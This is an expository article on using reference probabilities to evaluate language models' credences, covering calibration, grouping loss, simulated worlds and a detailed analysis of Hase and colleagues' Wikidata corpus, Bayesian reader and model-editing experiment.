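# Reference probabilities for testing the credences of language models

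## What a reference probability is and why one is wanted

A reference probability is a number used to check a language model's confidence in a claim. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text, the corpus, to predict how a given text continues; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a user asks where a person was born, the model gives an answer, and suitable methods can also measure its *credence* in that answer, which is its degree of confidence expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If the model has a credence of 0.9 in a claim whose reference probability is 0.7, it is 20 percentage points too confident. This comparison is meaningful only if the reference probability comes from a source other than the model, such as the corpus or statistics about the world.

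In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) point out that researchers routinely attribute credences to language models, but they find the evidence that models really have credences inconclusive. Comparison with a reference probability is possible even while that question is open, because it requires only a number that somebody proposes to treat as the model's credence.

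Most of the claims in question are *atomic claims*, which assert one fact and contain no "and", "or" or "not", such as "Arthur Green was educated at Yale". In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) write such claims as a subject, a relation and an object, which makes them easy to count in a text. Compound claims are harder to handle because their probability also depends on how their parts are related. If two atomic claims each have a probability of 0.7, the claim that both are true can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

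Logic and probability theory place some constraints on credences without any outside reference. A set of credences is *coherent* if they can all come from one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete way the world could be. Coherent credences in a claim and its negation must therefore add up to 1. But we cannot use coherence to choose between a model with a credence of 0.9 in "Arthur Green was educated at Yale" and 0.1 in its negation, and a model with credences of 0.2 and 0.8, because both satisfy this rule.

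Researchers usually measure a model's confidence in one of two ways. The first uses the probability that the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers can look up how much probability the model gives to "Yale" after "Arthur Green was educated at", or estimate this by asking many times and counting the answers. The second is to ask the model to state a percentage. The two results can differ for the same answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of a question about Beyoncé's latest album. A model might give a probability of 80% to the answer "Cowboy Carter", or a probability of 100% to the longer answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". In the second case, the stated confidence is 80%, but the token probability of the title is 100%. Researchers disagree about which measure should count as the credence. Below, c stands for whichever one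 an experimenter has chosen.

### Why labels and calibration are not enough

Most evaluations of a model's confidence use no reference probability. Instead, evaluators label each claim in the test true or false and compare the model's credences with the labels. But a single label is weak evidence of whether a credence was justified. Suppose the model's credence in a claim is 0.9. If the claim is true, a higher credence would have scored better, even if the evidence justified no more than 0.7. If the claim is false, the credence looks too high, but it may still have been justified, because claims that deserve a credence of 0.9 are false one time in ten. A single label can refute only a credence of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Real data seldom offer more than one label per case, and *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty.

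The usual remedy is to pool many claims. A model is *calibrated* if its credences match the shares of claims that prove true, so that nine in ten of the claims to which it gives 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is useful to know about, but it describes the whole pool and doesn't show whether the credence in a particular claim is right. A model can give 0.9 to a claim that deserves 0.7 and still be perfectly calibrated, provided that for every such claim it also gives 0.9 to two certain truths. Likewise, if only eight in ten of the claims given 0.9 are true, the model is overconfident about them on average, but one of them may still deserve 0.95.

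Calibration is a weak requirement. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) consider a model that reports its overall accuracy as its credence in every answer. If it gets 60% of the questions right and reports 0.6 each time, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it treats its safest answers and its wildest guesses alike. They add that a model is calibrated only relative to a set of questions. If the set is restricted to the questions the model answers wrongly, the same credences are badly calibrated. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them do have cancer, but the group may consist of one half in which everybody has it and another half in which 20% do. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration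 over a whole series of forecasts as a minimal "sanity check", which forecasts of very different quality can pass.

Proofs limit how much a cleverer test could learn from the same labels. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that where no two cases are exactly alike, no procedure can tell from a finite set of outcomes whether a forecaster that uses no randomness is calibrated on each single case, trivially bad standards aside. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes another result, which it credits to Sandroni. If an expert who knows the true probability of every event is sure to pass a test of outcomes, an algorithm without this knowledge can pass it too, on any sequence of outcomes. Other researchers have found tests that do distinguish the expert from the algorithm, but these tests compare two forecasters, one of whom must already be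 forecasting the true probabilities.

### What a known probability adds

A short calculation shows what is missing. Let r be the probability that a claim is true, c the model's credence, and let the error be the squared distance between c and the label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. With probability r the claim is true and the error is (1 − c)²; with probability 1 − r it is false and the error is c². The expected error is therefore

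r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term (c − r)² is the error due to the model's credence, measured as the squared gap between that credence and the probability. The term r(1 − r) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the credence were exactly right. If r = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the error is 0.01 seven times in ten and 0.81 three times in ten, which averages to 0.25. Only 0.04 of that comes from the model's 20 points of excess confidence, and the other 0.21 would remain without it.

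A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads also has an expected error of 0.25, but this time the credence is flawless. An evaluator who sees only labels can at best estimate the total error, which is the same in both cases. If the reference probability r is known, the evaluator can subtract it from the credence c to get the gap directly, without any label.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the gap, averaged over many claims, into a *calibration loss*, the error that shows up in the pool's averages, and a *grouping loss*, the error that comes from giving the same credence to claims with different probabilities. In one of their illustrations, a calibrated score of 0.7 covers two kinds of case, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. If the two are equally common, the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01, and the unavoidable part is the average of 0.24 and 0.16,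 or 0.20. One can find a lower bound for the grouping loss without knowing the probabilities, by dividing the cases into subgroups and comparing how often the labels come out true.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, did this for language models. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Across all 5,000 people, the confidence was close to the share of correct answers. When they split the results by nationality, the confidence was satisfactory for American and French people but badly wrong for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. Checking subgroups can therefore reveal errors that don't show up in the pooled results. But it can't show whether the confidence in a single claim is right, because people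 within a subgroup also differ from one another.

Researchers can calculate r exactly if they build the cases themselves. Dai and colleagues wrote three simulated worlds with fixed rules for generating every case, and turned the cases into short memos for models to read. In one world, a worker creates a file name containing 16 letters. With probability 1/2 it hides a secret letter at a certain position; otherwise all the letters are random. In one memo, the secret is known to be a letter from a to h, and the letter at the critical position is an h. An h would appear there with probability 1/8 if the worker had hidden the secret, and 1/26 if it had not. The probability that the worker hid the secret is therefore 1/8 divided by (1/8 + 1/26), which is 26/34, or about 0.765. A model that reports 0.9 for this memo is about 13 points too high, whatever the case's label.

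Models are not shown the rules in these worlds. They learn from example memos with their outcomes, and the exact probabilities can be used to check whether the examples help. In simulated peer review, the examples seem to have hurt one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its average distance from the true probabilities roughly doubled, from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does for logarithmic scoring what (c − r)² does for squared error. Results for this model varied considerably from run to run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Dai and colleagues also ran a calibration test across subgroups on the exact probabilities themselves, and chance variation in the labels alone produced an estimated error above zero at every sample size they tried.

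### Three numbers for one birthplace

Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences that give a certain person's birthplace. Seven give Lyon and three give Paris. A model trained on this corpus has a credence of 0.9 that the person was born in Lyon. It is hard to tell whether that credence is too high, because nobody wrote the rules that assign birthplaces to real people, so we can't use them to calculate a probability for comparison.

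The person has only one birthplace, so anyone who finds the birth certificate can put the probability at 1 or 0. If that were the reference, any credence below 1 in a true claim would be too low. A probability between 0 and 1 makes sense only relative to limited information. This is also true in the simulated worlds, where hidden facts settle each outcome and the 0.765 reflects what the memo leaves out. When the information is the corpus, however, r could mean at least three numbers, and they can be far apart.

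The easiest reference probability to obtain is the *claim frequency*, the share of the relevant sentences that assert the claim, which here is 7/10, or 0.7. It is also close to what a model's basic training aims at, since a model that reproduced its corpus faithfully would complete "The birthplace is" with "Lyon" seven times in ten. However, the frequency describes what people write, which can differ from what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. It also gives the example of a model that says the Earth is flat in 10% of its answers because about 10% of people think so. That figure may summarise opinion accurately, but it is absurd as a credence that the Earth is flat.

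Another candidate is the share of relevantly similar people for whom the claim is true. This share is a fact about the world, but it depends on who counts as similar, a decision known as the choice of a *reference class*. Of all people born in France, perhaps one or two in a hundred were born in Lyon. Of people whose birthplace is reported in ten sentences, with seven naming one city and three naming another, the majority city might be correct for 95 in 100 (an invented figure; the real one would have to be measured). Both shares are sound statistics, and the person belongs to both groups. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, data do not uniquely determine the probability of an individual case.

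The last candidate is the credence that a rational reader of the corpus should have, which depends on what the reader assumes about the sentences. Suppose Lyon and Paris are the only possibilities and equally likely beforehand, and each sentence has a probability of 0.8 of being right, independently of the others. Each sentence for Lyon then multiplies the odds in favour of Lyon by 4, and each sentence for Paris divides them by 4. With seven sentences for Lyon and three for Paris, the odds are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, and the credence in Lyon is 0.996. If the reader then learns that the seven sentences for Lyon all copy one source, while the three for Paris are independent, the seven count as one. The odds drop to 1 to 16, and the credence in Lyon to about 0.06. Hase and colleagues, who take Bayesian reasoning of this kind as their gold standard, concede that two readers with different background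 beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

The model's 0.9 is 20 points above the claim frequency, about 10 points too low for a reader who trusts ten independent sentences, and 84 points too high for a reader who has discovered the copying. The three kinds of number agree only in special cases, such as when the majority city is right for exactly 70% of the people with a seven-to-three split and the reader knows only this.

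Researchers have used different kinds of reference probability. Those who write training texts in known proportions, or who count facts in existing training data, use claim frequencies. Those who start from surveys use shares of a population. Hase and colleagues used a rational reader, which they built as a Bayesian model that learns from the same sentences as the language model.

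## Fitting a Bayesian model to a corpus built from Wikidata

Hase and colleagues built their rational reader to study *model editing*, which means adjusting a trained model's parameters to change its answer to a particular question. Developers might do this when Beyoncé releases another album, because retraining the model would be slow and expensive. But a new fact usually bears on other facts. Suppose a model names an architecture school as the place where Arthur Green studied, and we edit it to name Yale instead. Its credence that he is an architect should then fall, but not to zero, because some Yale graduates are architects. To check the edited model's credence, we need a reference probability for "Arthur Green is an architect" after the edit.

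### Why the numbers could not come from people

Earlier tests of editing mostly did not use such numbers. Their designers sorted other facts into those that follow from the edited fact and those that it does not affect. In *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, a 2024 talk, Hase gives an example from a test set he helped make in 2021. When the edited fact is "Vipers are vertebrates", the claim "Vipers have brains" follows from it, whereas "Vipers are venomous" counts as neutral. The neutral label is questionable, because someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a vertebrate should change their credence that it is venomous, unless venom is equally common among vertebrates and invertebrates.

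It is much harder to say how large the change should be. Hase and colleagues don't expect asking people to work. They imagine a newly discovered species known only to be a vertebrate. Most people don't know enough zoology to say how likely it is to be venomous. Zoologists know more, but they can reasonably disagree, because the evidence about existing species is incomplete and nobody knows which species are still undiscovered. People also have trouble giving well-calibrated probabilities when they are very uncertain.

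Suppose half the annotators answer 10% and the other half answer 70%. The average is 40%, an answer no annotator gave, and a majority vote would ignore one of the two groups. Judgments sometimes cluster around two values like this when people rate how strongly one sentence supports another. According to Hase and colleagues, researchers have no agreed method for turning such judgments into a single label.

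Some questions would be difficult even for an ideal expert. If we learned from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world that most resembles ours, but it is often unclear which one that is. Hase and colleagues therefore see no clear answer to what probability an edited model should then assign to Obama being American.

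As with the sentences about Lyon, the right answer also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox, a puzzle about evidence. Suppose every raven you have seen is black, and only one object in the world remains unobserved. If that object turns out to be a green apple, you can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unobserved, you would learn almost nothing about ravens from seeing the same apple.

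Hase and colleagues responded by dropping real-world questions from their experiment. They wrote a corpus about a partly invented world and chose a Bayesian model with an explicit prior, the set of probabilities it assigns before it is fitted to any text. Together, the corpus and the prior determine a probability for every atomic claim.

### Building the corpus

Hase and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a free database maintained by volunteers, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They read the first 2 million entries of an existing extract, left out a few very general items, such as the relation "given name", and kept ten relations that often occur together for the same subject. Where a subject had several objects for one relation, such as two occupations, they arbitrarily kept one, so that every question has a single answer. This left about 160,000 facts,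 of which they used 100,000.

Each atomic sentence in the corpus puts the three parts in a row, as in "Arthur Green occupation architect". The language has no paraphrases, so a program can find all the evidence for a claim by counting identical sentences. This avoids much of the difficulty of ordinary text, in which writers can express the same fact in many ways.

The ten relations form five pairs. In each pair, a subject's *upstream property* makes certain *downstream properties* more likely without guaranteeing them. For example, someone who studied at an architecture school is likely to be an architect.

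| Upstream relation | Downstream relation |
|---|---|
| educated at | occupation |
| place of birth | citizenship |
| position | sports team |
| sport | located in time zone |
| instance of | country |

To choose these pairs, Hase and colleagues calculated how often each relation occurs together with each of the others. They then used linear programming, an optimisation method, to find the pairing with the highest overall frequency. This is why a subject's sport is paired with its time zone, although few people would think that one depends on the other. In the invented world it does, because Hase and colleagues generated the sentences that way.

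The corpus contains ten atomic sentences for each fact, some of which were deliberately made to disagree. For about 80% of the facts, no upstream property is known. The sentences for each of these facts name either the object recorded in Wikidata, with a probability of at least 0.6, or a single wrong object selected at random. For example, seven sentences might give a person's birthplace as Lyon and three as Paris. A language model has nothing to infer in these cases and can only memorise which object is more common.

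The other 20% of the facts are downstream facts about subjects whose upstream property is known. Hase and colleagues drew these from the facts about everybody in their Wikidata sample with the same upstream property. If Arthur Green studied at an architecture school, they drew his occupation from those of all its alumni, regardless of his real occupation. Where the most common occupation had a share below 0.6, they raised it to 0.6 and reduced the others so that the shares still summed to 1. A sculptor who attended a school full of architects is therefore called an architect in most of the sentences about her. In this world, the correct answer to a question about somebody's occupation is the most common occupation among the alumni of their school.

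Hase and colleagues also required at least six of the ten sentences for each fact to name the most probable object, and redrew the sentences if fewer did. This makes the corpus less noisy than the probabilities alone would. If the most probable object has a probability of exactly 0.6, more than a third of sets of ten contain it five times or fewer. Discarding these sets raises its average count from six to about seven, so the seven-to-three split in the birthplace example is typical of the noisiest facts in the corpus.

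For each fact, the corpus also contains ten sentences that call a claim true or false, such as "Arthur Green educated at Yale is true". These are as noisy as the atomic sentences, since the proportion of "true" to "false" matches the proportion of atomic sentences that name the most probable object. Hase and colleagues then added sentences with "and", "or" and "not", which often combine claims about different subjects. They labeled all of these correctly to make it easier for a language model to learn what the three words mean.

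The corpus has 1 million atomic sentences, 1 million true/false sentences and 400,000 logical sentences, with about 47,000 subjects and 20,000 objects. Hase and colleagues describe adding 20 logical sentences per subject, but 400,000 is only between eight and nine per subject. They grouped the sentences into 1.26 million documents, each with up to ten sentences that share a subject. The whole corpus has 204 million tokens. If each of the 2.4 million sentences appeared only once, they would average 85 tokens, far too many for sentences this short, so the documents presumably repeat sentences. If most documents are full, each sentence appears about five times.

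### From counts to probabilities

Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on this corpus and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to get reference probabilities. They did not use the probabilities from which they had drawn the sentences. A reader of the corpus doesn't know those probabilities, and they don't determine how a reader should respond to a new fact.

The Bayesian model is a *Categorical-Dirichlet model*. For each question, such as where a certain person was born, it assumes that every candidate object has a fixed but unknown share, and that each sentence names an object at random with these shares as the probabilities (a categorical distribution). Because the shares are unknown, the model also includes a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of shares. Hase and colleagues set all its parameters to 1, which makes every set of shares equally plausible at the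 start.

With Lyon and Paris as the only candidates, the shares come down to one unknown number, Lyon's share, which we can call θ. If θ is the true share, the probability of seven sentences for Lyon and three for Paris, in any particular order, is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Having read the ten sentences, the reader gives each possible value of θ a weight proportional to this probability. The reference probability for Lyon is the weighted average of θ:

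∫ θ · θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 8/12,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Nobody has to calculate integrals to use the model, because the result always has the same simple form. If c sentences name the object o, N sentences answer the question altogether, and there are K candidates, then

P(o | s, r) = (c + 1)/(N + K),

where s is the subject and r the relation. Each sentence counts as one observation, and the prior adds one imaginary observation for every candidate. In the birthplace example, this gives Lyon (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.67, and Paris 4/12, or about 0.33. A language model with a credence of 0.9 in Lyon is about 23 points too confident by this standard, compared with 20 points if we use the claim frequency of 0.7.

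The imaginary observations matter most when there is little text. With no sentences, the Bayesian model gives Lyon a probability of 1/2. After one sentence for Lyon, the probability is 2/3, although the claim frequency is 100%. With 700 sentences for Lyon and 300 for Paris, the probability is 701/1002, or just under 0.70, and the prior has almost no effect. If each of the ten sentences in the example appeared five times and we counted every copy, the probability would be 36/52, or 0.69.

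The number of candidates can matter much more. If there were 100 possible birthplaces, the same ten sentences would give Lyon a probability of 8/110, or 0.07, because the prior would add 98 imaginary observations for cities that no sentence mentions. The formula does not determine which objects should count as candidates. All the examples here use two candidates.

The Categorical-Dirichlet model predicts which city the next sentence will name. This is also a different question from the one the reader answered in giving Lyon a probability of 0.996. Further sentences in the same proportions would bring the model's probability for Lyon closer to 0.7, whereas they would have brought the reader's credence closer to 1.

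The true/false and logical sentences also provide evidence. A true sentence that joins two claims with "and" fully supports both, but one that joins them with "or" only partly supports each. For "or" sentences, Hase and colleagues weight the observation of each claim by the probability that the claim is true given that at least one of the two is. Suppose two independent claims each have a probability of 1/2. The probability that at least one is true is 3/4, so each claim's probability given that is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and the sentence counts as two thirds of an observation for each.

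Hase and colleagues have published their code, and the program that generates the dataset also calculates these weights. They list 12 open problems with model editing in the preprint and 13 in the version later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Both abstracts describe the Wikidata dataset and the Bayesian reader in the same words.

### Reaching a downstream claim

Counting sentences is enough for claims about a person's education or birthplace, but a person's occupation depends on where they studied, and the corpus may disagree about that. The Bayesian model therefore considers each possible school in turn. It takes the probability that somebody from that school has the occupation, multiplies it by the probability that this person went there, and adds up the results. In the notation of Hase and colleagues, with *u* for upstream and *d* for downstream, the formula is

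P(o_d | s, r_d) = Σ P(o_d | r_d, r_u, o_u) × P(o_u | s, r_u),

where the sum runs over all the possible upstream objects o_u.

Here is an invented example. Six sentences say that Arthur Green studied at an architecture school and four say that he studied at Yale. With these two candidates, the counting rule gives the architecture school a probability of 7/12 and Yale 5/12. Suppose that 80% of the architecture school's alumni are architects, compared with 10% of Yale's. The reference probability that Arthur Green is an architect is then

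(7/12 × 0.8) + (5/12 × 0.1) ≈ 0.51.

A reader who assumed he attended the architecture school, because most of the sentences name it, would arrive at a probability of 0.80. The 29-point difference comes entirely from the uncertainty about his school. If the two schools produced the same share of architects, neither this uncertainty nor any edit to his place of education would affect the probability.

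The Bayesian model also gets the shares of 80% and 10% from the corpus, by counting the occupations of everybody who attended each school. The text often gives more than one school for the same person, so Hase and colleagues divide each person's occupation counts between the schools in proportion to how often the text names each one. Suppose 80% of the sentences about somebody's education name Harvard and 20% name Yale, and that of ten sentences about this person's occupation, seven give it as architect and three as carpenter. The model then counts 5.6 observations of an architect and 2.4 of a carpenter for Harvard, and 1.4 and 0.6 for Yale.

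These counts are pooled over all subjects, so the sentences about Arthur Green's own occupation have very little influence on the reference for it. If the architecture school has 100 alumni, each with ten sentences about their occupation, then ten sentences calling Arthur Green a carpenter make up only 1% of the evidence and would hardly change the reference for "Arthur Green is an architect". This is because Hase and colleagues made the corpus by drawing the occupations of all of a school's alumni from one set of shares.

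### Adding a new fact

Suppose somebody edits the language model to say that Arthur Green was educated at Yale. The reference probabilities have to change too, and the size of the change should depend on how good the evidence for the new fact is. Earlier tests provided no such evidence. An edit might place the Space Needle in London, for example, without citing a source, and the tests treated every edit as certain.

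Hase and colleagues instead treat a new fact as additional sentences in the corpus. Adding a fact with a weight of n has the same effect as reading n more sentences that assert it. If c of the original N sentences already named the new object, its probability becomes

(c + n + 1)/(N + n + K).

Hase and colleagues define two possible weights. One is a fixed weight of 1,000 sentences. In the example, this raises the probability of Yale from 5/12 to 1005/1012, or 0.993, and lowers the probability of the architecture school to 7/1012, or 0.007. If the shares of architects among the alumni stay at 80% and 10%, the reference for "architect" falls to

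(0.007 × 0.8) + (0.993 × 0.1) ≈ 0.105.

It can't fall below 0.10, however strong the evidence for Yale, because one in ten Yale alumni is an architect.

The other option is the smallest weight that gives the new fact a probability of at least 0.95. To find it for Yale, we solve (5 + n)/(12 + n) ≥ 0.95, which gives 0.05n ≥ 6.4, so n ≥ 128. With 128 additional sentences, Yale has a probability of 133/140, which is exactly 0.95, and the reference for "architect" is 0.135. The table shows how the example changes as the weight increases.

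| Added sentences for Yale | Probability of Yale | Probability of the architecture school | Reference for "architect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.538 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.323 |
| 128 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.105 |

The minimum weight depends on what the corpus already contains. Raising the architecture school to 0.95 would take only 88 additional sentences, because it starts with six sentences in its favour and Yale has four. Half of the edits in the experiment confirm the object that already has the most support in the corpus, and the other half contradict it. A fixed weight would add the same amount of evidence for every edit, but the minimum weight adds more when the new fact contradicts the corpus, so every edited claim ends up with about the same probability.

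All of Hase and colleagues' reported results use the minimum weight, so the reference probability for the edited claim is about 0.95, and a language model that becomes completely certain of the new fact is about 5 points too confident. In the Arthur Green example, the model should lower its credence that he is an architect from 0.51 to 0.135. If its credence stayed at 0.51, it would be about 37 points too high.

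Hase and colleagues created 5,000 test cases in this way. For each one, they updated the Bayesian model with the new fact, recorded its probabilities and then restored it to its original state so that the edits did not accumulate. The claims they tested include the edited one, a downstream claim about the same subject where one exists, and claims about other subjects. 80% of the time, they chose a downstream claim whose most probable answer they expected to change. The reference probabilities for other subjects stay practically the same, so researchers can detect when an edit to Arthur Green's education also changes the language model's answers about somebody else.

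## What the Wikidata experiment found and what its reference assumes

Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on the invented corpus, so the corpus was its only source of information. The model has 83 million parameters and the same design as Mistral-7B, which is more than 80 times larger. Training covered the corpus five times, for a total of about 1 billion tokens, and took roughly 24 hours on a single graphics card. By the end, the model completed over 90% of the 100,000 facts correctly, where the correct completion is the object that appears in most of the sentences about that fact.

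To edit the model, they used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to some of the model's matrices. They used corrections of rank 1, the simplest kind, where each correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Each corrected matrix holds about a million numbers, but its correction needs only 2,560. For each edit, they made 40 small adjustments, all of which raised the probability of the new object after the exact words of the prompt, such as "Arthur Green educated at". According to studies they cite, this works about as well as more specialised editing methods.

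### What the edits changed

Accuracy in this experiment is the share of test claims for which the language model's top answer is also the most probable answer in the Bayesian model. The error is the mean of |c − r|, where c is the language model's token probability and r is the reference probability. A credence 20 points too high counts the same as one 20 points too low, so we can't tell from an average error of 0.2 whether the language model is overconfident.

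The table gives both measures before and after editing. The last two columns cover only the edits that should change the answer to a downstream question about the same subject.

| Claim tested | Accuracy, all edits | Error, all edits | Accuracy, downstream answer should change | Error, downstream answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited claim | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.04 |
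| Same subject, another relation | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Another subject, same relation | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Another subject, another relation | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.34 → 0.34 |

The figures before editing must come from comparing the unedited language model with the unedited reference. Half of the edits contradict the corpus, so an accuracy of 0.96 on the edited claims would otherwise be impossible.

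The method worked on the edited claim, reducing the error to 0.05, about what complete certainty in the new fact would produce. It hardly changed credences in claims about other subjects.

The edits failed on the downstream claims. When a new fact about somebody's education should have changed the most probable occupation, the language model gave the new answer in 1% of cases. It had given the right answer in 97% of these cases before the edit, and it seems to have mostly kept that old answer. If accuracy stayed the same in the other cases, about 18% of the 5,000 edits, or roughly 900, should have changed the most probable occupation.

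One of these edits moved Grace Stone Coates from a school called "scions" to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but not the new occupation.

Hase and colleagues looked separately at edits that corrected facts the language model had not learned in training, which is closer to how a developer would use the technique. Accuracy on the edited claims rose from 0 to 1.00, and accuracy on other claims about the same subject fell from 1.00 to 0.97.

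All these tests of the edited claim used the exact prompt from the edit, which makes them easy, and success on them may not carry over to ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested current editing methods in conditions closer to real question answering and measured a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports.

### Checks that need no reference

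Hase and colleagues also checked whether the language model's own probabilities fit together. For this they needed the probability of "true" after an unfinished sentence such as "Arthur Green educated at Yale is". Let T(A) be that probability for a claim A, and let B be another claim chosen at random. Each check measures the average distance between the two sides of an equation:

- True/false: the probability of "Yale" after "Arthur Green educated at" = T(A)
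- Negation: T(A) = 1 − T(not A)
- "And": T(A and B) = T(A) × T(B)
- "Or": T(A or B) = T(A) + T(B) − T(A) × T(B)

Before editing, the errors were 0.40 for true/false, 0.22 for negation, 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or". Editing raised the true/false error to 0.52 and left the others almost unchanged. The edit raised the probability of "Yale" close to 1, but the model's true/false answer to "Arthur Green educated at Yale is" did not change to match.

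The negation error is worse than it may look, because a model could get an error of zero by giving "true" a probability of 0.5 after every sentence (0.5 = 1 − 0.5).

The equations for "and" and "or" hold only if the two claims are independent, so a model with coherent credences in related claims could fail the check. But dependence between the claims cannot explain the whole result. A coherent probability for a conjunction differs from the product of the two claims' probabilities by at most 0.25. The average error for "and" was 0.34, so at least some of the language model's probabilities were incoherent, however the claims are related. The error for "or" was 0.21, which is too small to prove incoherence by itself. Hase and colleagues conclude that the model memorised the sentences containing these words without learning what the words mean.

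### How many answers are possible

The error measured against the Bayesian model depends on the reference as much as on the language model, and the reference depends on K, the number of candidate answers. If all ten sentences name Lyon, the reference probability for Lyon is 11/12, or 0.92, with two candidates and 11/1,010, or 0.01, with a thousand. A language model that is certain of Lyon is therefore 8 points too confident if there are two candidates and 99 points too confident if there are a thousand.

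The next table shows the size of this effect. The fourth column gives the error of a language model that reproduces a seven-to-three split exactly, with a credence of 0.7. The last column gives the reference probability for a claim that none of the original ten sentences made, after an edit with the fixed weight of 1,000 sentences.

| Candidates (K) | Reference, ten of ten | Reference, seven of ten | Error of a model at 0.7 | New claim after 1,000 sentences |
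|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.03 | 0.989 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.471 | 0.23 | 0.984 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.63 | 0.902 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.69 | 0.498 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.70 | 0.048 |

The paper gives no value for K. It describes the distributions as "over object entities", which suggests that K counts all of the roughly 20,000 objects in the corpus, but that reading fits poorly with the rest of the experiment. With K that large, a thousand sentences supporting a new fact would raise its probability to only about 5%, which would make the fixed weight a strange choice.

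Judging also from the accuracy figures, the program probably allows only a handful of candidates per question, perhaps just the objects named in the sentences about that subject. Suppose seven of ten sentences name Arthur Green's school and there are 20,000 candidate schools. His school would have a weight of 8, and the other candidates a combined weight of about 20,000. The reference for his occupation would then reflect almost nothing about him, and nearly everybody would have the same most probable occupation. The language model could not have agreed with such a reference on 97% of the downstream claims.

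A different prior would make the number of candidates matter less. If we share a single imaginary observation among all the candidates, instead of adding one for each, a candidate seen ten times out of ten gets a probability of 0.95 when there are two candidates and 0.91 when there are a thousand.

### Whose sentences count

For downstream claims, the reference also depends on which evidence we use. In the Arthur Green example, six sentences name an architecture school, where 80% of alumni are architects, and four name Yale, where 10% are. The formula of Hase and colleagues gives "Arthur Green is an architect" a reference of 0.51. Now suppose the corpus also has ten sentences about his occupation, of which seven call him an architect and three a carpenter. If we ignore his education and apply the counting rule to these ten sentences, with two candidates, the reference is 8/12, or 0.67.

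Both numbers come from the same corpus, and both are reasonable. Pooling suits the invented world, where one set of shares applies to all of a school's alumni. Once we know which school somebody attended, sentences about that person's occupation are no better evidence of the shares than sentences about the occupation of any other graduate of that school.

But we don't know which school Arthur Green attended, and the sentences about his occupation are evidence about it. A sentence calling him an architect is eight times as likely if he went to the architecture school (0.8 against 0.1). A sentence naming another occupation is two ninths as likely (0.2 against 0.9). The ten sentences multiply the odds in favour of the architecture school by 8⁷ × (2/9)³, or about 23,000. A reader who knew how the corpus was made would be practically certain that he attended it, and would have a credence of about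 0.80 that the next sentence will call him an architect. The printed formula leaves out this evidence because it infers the school only from the sentences about education.

The difference becomes much larger after an edit. Adding 128 sentences for Yale lowers the printed formula's reference for "architect" to 0.135. The reference from Arthur Green's own ten sentences stays at 0.67, because the added sentences are not about his occupation. The reader who combines all the evidence also stays at about 0.80, because the new sentences favour Yale by only 19 to 1, while the old ones about his occupation favour the architecture school by 23,000 to 1. A language model that keeps its credence at 0.70 is 56 points too high, 3 points too high or 10 points too low against these three references respectively.

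This weakens the most striking result of the experiment. If ten sentences discuss a man's profession and most of them call him an architect, learning that he studied at Yale is a poor reason to think he isn't one. A language model that keeps its old answer might be failing to use the new fact, but it might also be giving proper weight to direct evidence.

The lower reference is easier to defend if the edit specifies that the world has changed and the old sentences about occupation are out of date. It is also appropriate if we stipulate that Yale has a probability of 0.95 given all the evidence. But a bare edit does not include this kind of information. Hase and colleagues call this gap the "problem of missing context".

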